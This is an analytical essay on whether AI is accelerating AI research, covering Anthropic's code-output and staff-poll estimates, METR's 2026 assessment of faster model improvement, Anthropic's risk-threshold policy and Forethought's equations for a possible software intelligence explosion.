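AI also speeds up some kinds of coding more than others. An agent can produce a plotting script almost instantly, but a change to the main training run still needs careful checking. Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code, and AI makes them 23 times as fast at writing the first and 2.8 times as fast at writing the second. The uplift would then be 2.5. It ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 across the mixtures that Kwa finds plausible, so this correction is fairly small.

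Code that works but hardly matters may be a bigger problem. Kwa's colleagues at METR now make things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. They have even redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. At Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in its service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Customers presumably benefited, but fixing the service is different from finding a better way to train a model. Anthropic also writes code for its commercial products, and a new product feature can bring in a lot of money without speeding up research.

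The economic models account for some of this, because in them each extra line of code is worth less than the one before. They also imply a minimum value for the code people choose to write. If AI makes a minor task 25 times as fast, an hour on it produces what used to take 25 hours. A researcher who chooses that over an hour of coding an important experiment by hand must think that what used to be an hour of minor work is worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as an hour on the experiment.

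That reasoning works only if researchers choose their tasks sensibly, and they may not, because many people find coding with AI fun. Someone who spends an afternoon building an attractive dashboard may enjoy the work without advancing the research much. They may also misjudge how much AI is helping, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. In the models, the extra coding would count as evidence that code had become very valuable. Kwa expects this error to grow as AI gets faster, whereas padding should inflate the count by a roughly constant factor.

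Nate Rush, one of the researchers who ran that trial, thinks these problems could defeat the argument. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of it has very little value, then eight times the code is only about 2.7 times as much useful code. The square root of that is 1.6. Kwa accepts that each problem is plausible, but thinks the problems would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2. His central estimate is about 2.5.

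Rush's example shows how little it takes to change the conclusion. With β at one half, an uplift of 2 requires four times as much useful code, so the uplift falls below 2 if the eightfold figure overstates useful output by more than a factor of two. The 45-fold figure would have to overstate it by more than a factor of eleven. The 45-fold figure is therefore stronger evidence that researchers' output has at least doubled, though it gives a much less precise estimate of the increase. Anthropic could narrow the range by having people or AI strip unnecessary lines from samples of its old and new code, and by checking how much of the remaining code any research project used.

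### From faster researchers to faster progress

Since progress also depends on compute, its pace rises by less than researcher uplift. Ryan Greenblatt proposes a rule for converting one into the other in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from April 2026 published by an AI safety research group:

research speed = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

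If both inputs double, research goes twice as fast. If only the researchers speed up, the second term stays at 1, and an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. The exponents are informed guesses, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labour. Over that range, the same uplift would make research 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast.

Kwa treats 1.77 as the overall R&D speed-up, but Greenblatt applies the rule only to software progress. He attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. The overall pace therefore rises by a factor of (2/3 × 1.77) + 1/3, or about 1.5.

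The difference matters when comparing the results with Anthropic's safety policy, which treats AI doubling the pace of progress as a threshold for serious risk. To double the pace, researcher uplift would have to be about 3.5 by Kwa's estimate and 5.3 by Greenblatt's. Greenblatt thinks the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8. In April Anthropic suggested that it would need roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which would be an uplift of about 40 if its staff's own estimates were right. Greenblatt thinks a true fortyfold uplift would far more than double the pace.

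Under Greenblatt's full rule, the 45-fold code figure would correspond to progress 1.7 to 3 times as fast, for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. That range includes the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The code count is too hard to interpret to confirm that decision, so it is better to measure the pace of progress directly.

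### The dispute over a fourfold gain

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question, but it finds the general claim plausible.

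Greenblatt himself guessed about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He had low confidence in this guess, but thought Anthropic employees who had considered the matter carefully would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he believed the fourfold figure, he would expect an Automated Coder in about 1.3 years instead of four.

Much of his objection is that a fourfold gain in productivity could mean very different things:

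- Everyone at the company works four times as fast, which is the meaning Kwa uses.
- The company has four times as many staff of the same quality. This is worth much less, because four people can't always do in a week what one person does in four.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This can be true even if much of that work was not worth doing.
- AI does three-quarters of the work, which is hard to convert into any of the others.

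When Greenblatt wrote, Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll. Anthropic later explained that the poll asked about output on the kinds of projects people would have been working on regardless. This answers part of the objection, since it should exclude most of the dashboards and long-postponed repairs. But respondents still had to imagine working without AI, and people tend to find it easier to remember the tasks that a new model sped up than the ones it didn't.

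Code output from the same months suggests an uplift below four. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff produced 5.8 times as much code as before, for which Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of 2.4. If only a third of that increase was real, as in Rush's example, the uplift was 1.4. Greenblatt's guess falls between the two. Even if the whole increase was real, AI would also have had to make everything other than coding about 2.8 times as productive for the poll to be right. That seems too high for a model whose benefits, Anthropic said in April, were concentrated in engineering and not in research judgement.

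By Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold uplift would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, and an uplift of 1.55 would make it only about 1.2 times as fast. He suggests that Anthropic, or preferably an outside group, survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about how much AI helps. A few dozen careful answers to a precise question would be more useful than a larger poll in which people may have interpreted the question differently.

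## Measuring whether AI is already speeding up an AI company

Another way to measure a company's rate of progress is to check whether its newer models improve on their predecessors faster than older models did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, uses this approach. It avoids guessing what a line of code is worth, but it doesn't show why progress sped up.

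### What METR had access to

METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

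METR controlled the methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline requests and redact anything that wasn't already public. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague with no such conflict had reviewed this person's work.

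### How the index compares models

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later ones pass nearly all of an easy test. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR used Anthropic's version, called AECI.

Both versions use item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ. Each test item has a difficulty b and a slope a, which sets how sharply success rises with ability. Epoch AI gives this formula for a similar index that it built from mathematics questions:

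chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises its success rate to 73%, a second to 88%, a third to 95% and a fourth to 98%. The first unit adds 23 percentage points and the fourth adds three, but both raise the index by the same amount.

A program fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes to all the results at once. Two models can be compared even if they took mostly different tests, as long as enough other results link those tests. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

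Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's documentation, so few results link Anthropic's data to Epoch's that their scores are not directly comparable. The choice of tests also changes. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, down from 25 at earlier launches, and that all the values on Anthropic's chart had moved slightly.

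### From 1.9 to anything between 1.1 and 2.9

METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the more basic problem that how much improvement a point represents depends on assumptions about the tests' difficulty. Suppose a company's best score rises from 140 to 150 in one year and from 150 to 169 in the next, which looks like a 1.9-fold acceleration. If a point above 150 represents only 60% as much improvement as a point below it, the true figure is 1.14. When METR varied its assumptions about difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

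Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, and METR offers two explanations. Benchmark scores may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case some of the later rise isn't real and the 1.9 estimate is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the comparison may be unfair to Anthropic and the 1.9 estimate would not change.

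Mowshowitz (2026), who largely supports METR's conclusion, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with no change in the trend before or after. Adding the later internal models makes that reading much harder to defend. The difference matters because a single jump would raise the average for a year and then have no further effect, while a steeper trend would keep widening the gap. To place unreleased models on the same timeline, METR used the date on which most of Anthropic's employees could first use them.

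METR judges overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement rests partly on evidence other than the index, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the result.

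The index measures work without clear answers less well. A model could gain many points by getting better at programming and mathematics while barely improving at choosing which experiment to run. Models are also approaching the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so a shrinking number of hard tests determines the scores of the newest models.

### Progress has sped up before

AI progress had already accelerated once, before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public index grew about 90% faster from April 2024 onward. METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

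In April 2026 Epoch AI tested this more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four measures of progress, and checked how well each curve predicted the later results. Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a collection of mathematics tests. The best explanation was one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. But several other curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the analysis doesn't show exactly how fast progress had become.

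Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not accelerate. In this test, a model has five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of test, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so most of it falls after the industry had already sped up. The recent acceleration METR found therefore can't just be the arrival of reasoning models counted a second time. But the pace nearly doubled in 2024, when Anthropic's staff were still pasting snippets from chatbots, so a doubling is not in itself evidence that AI is doing the research, since a better training method can have the same effect.

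Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025. A company that falls behind and then catches up will seem to accelerate even if the industry as a whole does not. That would help explain why the figure for all developers is only 1.4.

Growth in AI companies' combined revenue can speed up even if no company grows faster than before. The writer Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

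### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

The arithmetic from there is short. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old pace, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72. AI's contribution would then make progress 1.72 times as fast, which rounds to the 1.7 that forecasters quote. (Mowshowitz also mentions a figure of 1.7, but that is an earlier estimate of the whole acceleration, from before the newest internal models were included.) The result changes a lot with both inputs:

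| Overall pace compared with before | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.8 times | 1.90 | 2.44 | 2.80 |

The calculation also mixes two periods. The 1.9 is an average over the year from October 2025, while the 80% is a guess about the end of that year. If AI's share was much lower at the start, its average contribution over the year was below 1.72. Its contribution at the end of the year could still have been above 1.72 if the pace was rising then.

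Anthropic's staff don't agree on what is causing the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right about their own teams. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers had seen "signs of life". So if AI is causing most of the acceleration, it is mainly by helping people.

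A cleaner test would take AI away from some research teams for a few months and compare their progress with that of teams that kept it. Anthropic is unlikely to agree to that, and the developers in METR's study would not give up AI even for single tasks.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to the researcher uplift it would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

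Faster researchers don't make training compute grow faster, so software progress has to more than double for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the necessary increase at about 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Software progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally, researcher uplift has to be the square of that increase, or 4 to 9 times.

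Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because after months of faster progress researchers have used up the easier ideas sooner. Keeping up the same pace now takes more work, so an uplift that was enough to double the pace last winter would no longer be enough.

This is far above the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output in the second quarter, though AI had several more months to improve before METR finished. Much of the difference comes from the starting point. If we start from 1.72 instead of 2 and apply Greenblatt's rule from the previous section, software progress would be about 2.1 times as fast and researcher uplift would be about 3.8. These figures leave out Cotra's allowance for used-up ideas, and the size of that allowance is a guess.

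Cotra points out that a tenfold uplift agrees well with what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, where people voted by adding emoji to a message, staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treats this result as very loose evidence. Staff had reported a fourfold gain in March, which already looked too high. The agreement would mean more if there were a good reason to think they had become better at judging their own speed.

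Anthropic's automation levels instead measure who is leading the work. If the 26% of research and development that Claude led in August used to take 26% of people's time and now takes none, then by Amdahl's law that change alone would make research only 1.35 times as fast. To reach an uplift of 3.8, people would also have to work about four times as fast as before on the roughly 64% in which Claude collaborated without leading. This is possible if that work is mostly programming, but it would be surprising if it is mostly deciding what to try.

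The levels are better for tracking how far automation has spread than for measuring how much it speeds up work. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from them that Claude would lead Anthropic's research in mid-2027. But the levels don't record how much time people spend supervising the work Claude leads.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for its view of AI's share are also largely hidden, so outsiders can't tell whether 80% is a reasonable guess or whether 50% would fit the evidence equally well.

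Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that they made METR's work harder to check. Not wanting to help competitors is a plausible reason for hiding a training method, but a weaker one for hiding a rough estimate of how much faster research has become, unless competitors could work out the method from the number.

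Supporters and critics interpret the redactions differently. Mowshowitz thinks the public figures are only the part of the case that METR was allowed to publish, and that the full case is stronger. Brinsa objects that readers got a verdict without the evidence for it, and that delay matters here because a model can be helping to build its successor before anyone outside the company knows it exists. The hidden evidence may not be decisive, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together.

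Even so, METR's judgement is stronger evidence than the public index. The index alone would support almost anything from a slight acceleration to a near-tripling of the pace. The judgement that the pace has roughly doubled comes from people who saw the rest of the evidence and had not expected this result. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts most of the qualifications but still considers the finding significant, which seems right.

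### The risk reports and the early-warning threshold

METR has twice reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it.

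Much of METR's criticism was about Anthropic's survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate a key field, as did the lack of any reports of the model doing so.

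By August the main disagreement was about speed. Anthropic said in its second report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that it was plausible the company had already passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, so it thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by writing "roughly two" instead of "less than two".

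*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published on the same day as its main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two views are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

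Part of the dispute comes from how Anthropic words the threshold. Cotra summarises the July version of its policy as requiring that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI's automation of research be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings meet both conditions. If the policy instead required AI's contribution alone to double the pace, the central estimate of 1.72 would fall short.

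The baseline is also open to argument. If Anthropic was unusually slow from March 2024 to October 2025, its fastest earlier rate was higher than METR's baseline, and the threshold is further away than it looks. But AI was already helping with some of the work by 2025. That would have made the baseline faster than progress without AI, and so brought the threshold closer. In any case, Anthropic doesn't have to wait for its measured pace to double, because the policy also counts an expected doubling.

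## Modelling whether AI research by AI would keep accelerating

METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but a speed-up like this can happen once and go no further. If a company handed all its research to AI and software progress became eight times as fast, it would make eight years of software improvements in one year, but there would be no explosion if the pace then stayed the same. The usual test is whether each doubling of software efficiency would take less time than the last, with AI doing all the research on a fixed number of chips.

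### The equations

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) applies this test with three equations, adapted from a standard economic model of how research produces new technology:

Ṡ = a R^λ S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

- S is the level of AI software, and Ṡ is how fast it is rising. Software "doubles" when it improves by as much as if the company could run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips.
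- R is the total research input, which combines labour and compute.
- L is the labour that goes into research. AI does all of this work, so L rises in proportion to S.
- C is the compute available for experiments, which stays constant.
- α, between 0 and 1, is how much labour matters to research compared with compute.
- λ is below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate or obstruct each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".
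- β is how much harder it gets to find the next improvement as software gets better.
- a, b, c and d are constants that set the starting pace.

Each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λα), but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the pace by 2^β. Forethought's central values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β. With these values, the larger workforce raises the pace by 23% and the loss of easier ideas lowers it by 16%, so progress is about 3.5% faster than before the doubling.

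Two combinations of these symbols are enough to describe the result. One is p = λα, the number of times the pace doubles if the amount of labour suddenly doubles. The other is r = λα/β, the returns to software R&D, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The equations then reduce to a single rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

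If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas each takes longer if r is below 1. In the earlier example of AI researchers writing papers, r is 0.63 if each halving of costs takes three times as many papers as the last, and 1.71 if it takes one and a half times as many.

While r determines whether progress accelerates, p affects how sharply. Forethought's March 2025 illustration of the idea left out the stepping-on-toes effect, which amounts to setting p to 1. With an r of 3, if the first doubling took a month, the next three would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With the same r and a p of 0.3, they would take 26, 23 and 20 days.

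### A worked example

Forethought assumes that software doubles every three months before full automation. It started from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. It shortened this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, and then to three because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies of the old AI.

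If full automation makes software progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days. The table below applies the rule with p at 0.3 and no upper limit on how good software can get. It covers the equivalent of three years of overall AI progress. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so this equals six years of software progress, or 24 doublings.

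| r | Change in each doubling time | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 22 months | 152 years |
| 0.8 | 5% longer | 4.8 months | 17 months |
| 1 | None | 3.8 months | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 3.2 months | 6.2 months |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 2.1 months | 2.6 months |

Ten doublings of software efficiency, about a thousandfold gain, would take 30 months at the pace before automation. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 leads to an intelligence explosion instead of progress that fizzles out, but it shortens those ten doublings by only about a month and a half. The initial speed-up from automation has a larger effect on how long they take. With r at 1.2, they would take 13 months if automation initially doubled the pace, and less than four weeks if it initially made progress 32 times as fast.

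A fizzle could therefore look a lot like an explosion for the first few months. At an r of 0.8, software would still double about 19 times in the first year, compared with four times a year before automation. The difference grows later, because small changes in each doubling time compound. The two would be hard to tell apart from the first few doublings, especially since a 3% change in doubling time is much smaller than the errors in any current measure of AI progress.

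### Where the initial speed-up comes from

To estimate the initial speed-up, Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The gain from speed is larger because a single fast researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Together these make software progress about 15 times as fast.

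Five AI researchers answered survey questions about the same scenario. They typically estimated that overall progress would be 5 times as fast, which implies a tenfold speed-up in software. But when they estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and better use of small experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up in software.

Forethought chose a median of eight, partly because weaker AI systems will have found many of the easier improvements before full automation arrives. The eightfold gain is relative to the pace of 2020 to 2024, so some of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic may already be part of it, leaving less for full automation to add.

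### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI company, so researchers estimate r from fields where people do the research. When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, Forethought notes that the typical class of computer algorithm improved by 28% a year over several decades, while the number of people working in programming grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Forethought warns against relying much on this figure.

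Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared this simple division with more careful statistical methods. (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are also two of the founders of Mechanize.) They applied the methods to several kinds of software:

| Field | What became more efficient | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | Computing time | 0.83 |
| Linear programming, a way of finding the best plan under constraints | Computing time | 1.1 |
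| Image recognition | Training compute | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of experience needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | Computing time | 3.5 |

The chess estimate has by far the best data. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change and record how much it improves the program's play, which provides a detailed history of both effort and results. Even so, the estimate's 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that the record of results for each of the other fields is a single average growth rate. The 90% interval for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

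Epoch AI gives the chess result the most weight and concludes that the data are consistent with a software explosion but are not strong evidence for one. Forethought starts from the image-recognition result, which it calls the best-quality data on the question. That choice is defensible because image recognition is much closer to modern AI than a chess program is, but it is also what puts the starting figure above 1.

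More recent estimates are similar. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

But these values come from years when researchers had increasing amounts of compute. With compute fixed, only the labour part of research can grow. If labour accounts for half of research, as in Forethought's central case, values of 1.2 to 1.9 shrink to between 0.6 and 0.95, and progress slows down. The size of this correction is disputed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got different answers from two versions of their model.

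### What the historical data leave out

Erdil and colleagues describe a more basic problem: researchers often don't know what to count as research effort. For computer chess, they could count just the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who studies game-playing software. The smaller group usually grows faster when a field is new, so counting only that group makes r look lower.

Useful ideas also come from outside the field. Economists studying research productivity wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they couldn't say how much of the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs to count. Language models raise the same difficulty, since they use ideas first developed for image recognition.

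The statistical results can be surprisingly weak. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. Research effort presumably does matter, but data that can't establish this also can't distinguish an r of 0.9 from an r of 1.1.

The kind of efficiency measured also differs between fields. The equations require a measure of how much research work AI can do on a given number of chips. A method that makes training more efficient affects this amount only indirectly, and could raise it by more or less than the gain in training efficiency.

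### From 1.4 to 1.2

To get from image recognition to automated AI research, Forethought makes five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for methods that work only on larger computers | 1.7 |
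| Improvements get harder to find before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. The first doubles r, a factor Forethought chose because small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. With 1.7 and no other changes, r would have been 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold. Applied to the chess estimate, the same adjustments would have given about 0.7, although not all of them would make sense for a chess program.

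The last adjustment depends on when full automation arrives. Forethought subtracts 0.5 from r for software improvements that people and weaker AI systems would make by 2030. If automation comes sooner, more of the easy improvements will remain and r will be higher, so short timelines make an explosion more likely. Forethought had already made this point in March 2025, when it put r at about 0.5 to 2 with hardware held constant.

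### A ceiling on software

With r at 1.2, software in the worked example becomes infinitely good after about 11 months. Forethought prevents this by adding a ceiling, the best performance software could get from the available chips. Its model lowers r by the same amount with each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1, and progress stops accelerating, after software has covered a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling. If r starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for nearly three-quarters of them.

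Forethought estimates the distance to the ceiling by comparing AI to people. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 calculations while they grow up and learn a profession. Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10^28, or ten thousand times as many. Because both figures are very uncertain, it estimates that software could improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million before AI learned as efficiently as people do. It then allows a further factor of between ten thousand and ten billion for AI to become more efficient than people, partly because people spend much of their time learning things irrelevant to AI research and can't copy knowledge directly between brains.

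In total, this leaves room for software to improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16, which Forethought equates to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. The largest measured gain it cites is about a hundredfold over three years, so its estimate of the ceiling is mostly guesswork, as Forethought acknowledges.

### Three years in one, or ten

Forethought ran the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain quantities at random from these ranges:

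| Quantity | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software R&D, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. For progress within four months, the figures were about 40% and 10%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, and the first version of ChatGPT. Here, the same amount of progress would start from AI that already matched human researchers.

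These percentages depend heavily on the ranges that Forethought chose. About 58% of the range for r lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale Forethought used to draw values, so the choice of range alone put the chance that progress accelerates after automation at close to 60%. Lowering the whole range by a third, which would put the median at 0.8, would reduce that chance to about 40%. The simulation helps work out what a set of beliefs implies, but it adds no evidence that r is above 1.

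Forethought also tried a version of the model in which AI takes over research gradually. The chance of making three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of making ten years of progress rose from 17% to 32%. It rose mainly because this version starts earlier, when software has more room to improve and gains are easier to find. Forethought concludes that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but won't be thirty times as fast unless researchers discover a radically different approach to AI.

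### Whether faster and faster means infinite

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that progress can accelerate without leading to the "singularity" that many people associate with an intelligence explosion. A singularity is a date at which the equations give an infinite result. Without the ceiling, equations like Forethought's produce one whenever r is above 1, partly because they treat improvement as continuous. In reality a company has to build each new AI system before that system can help with the next one.

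Ord calls the time it takes to get from one generation of AI to the next the generation time. If it stays fixed at a month, AI can go through only twelve generations in a year. Even if each generation improved on the last by a larger factor, such as 2, then 4, then 16, so that progress was faster than exponential, the level of software would still be finite on every date. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. They would fit into two months if they took 1 month, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, halving each time. If they instead took 1 month, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on, the total time would grow without limit, so there would be no singularity.

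In the worked example with r at 1.2, the hundredth doubling would take less than nine hours. The AI from the ninety-ninth doubling would have to be in use and producing discoveries within that time, which is hard to believe if a company has to train a new model first. However, this objection applies mainly to the later doublings. The first ten take 8 to 11 days each, and some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, could be in use that quickly. When Forethought modelled retraining by using some of the efficiency gains to make training faster, its results changed by only one or two percentage points.

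Ord also objects that models of this kind describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Forethought includes gains in intelligence but converts them into an equivalent number of extra copies. That conversion may fail for the most difficult research, where no number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Ord considers an efficiency model something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

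### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

Even if r for software is below 1, progress could accelerate once AI also improves hardware. A 2026 growth model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek covers this case by linking software research to research in other sectors and to the wider economy. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek, report that in this model, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

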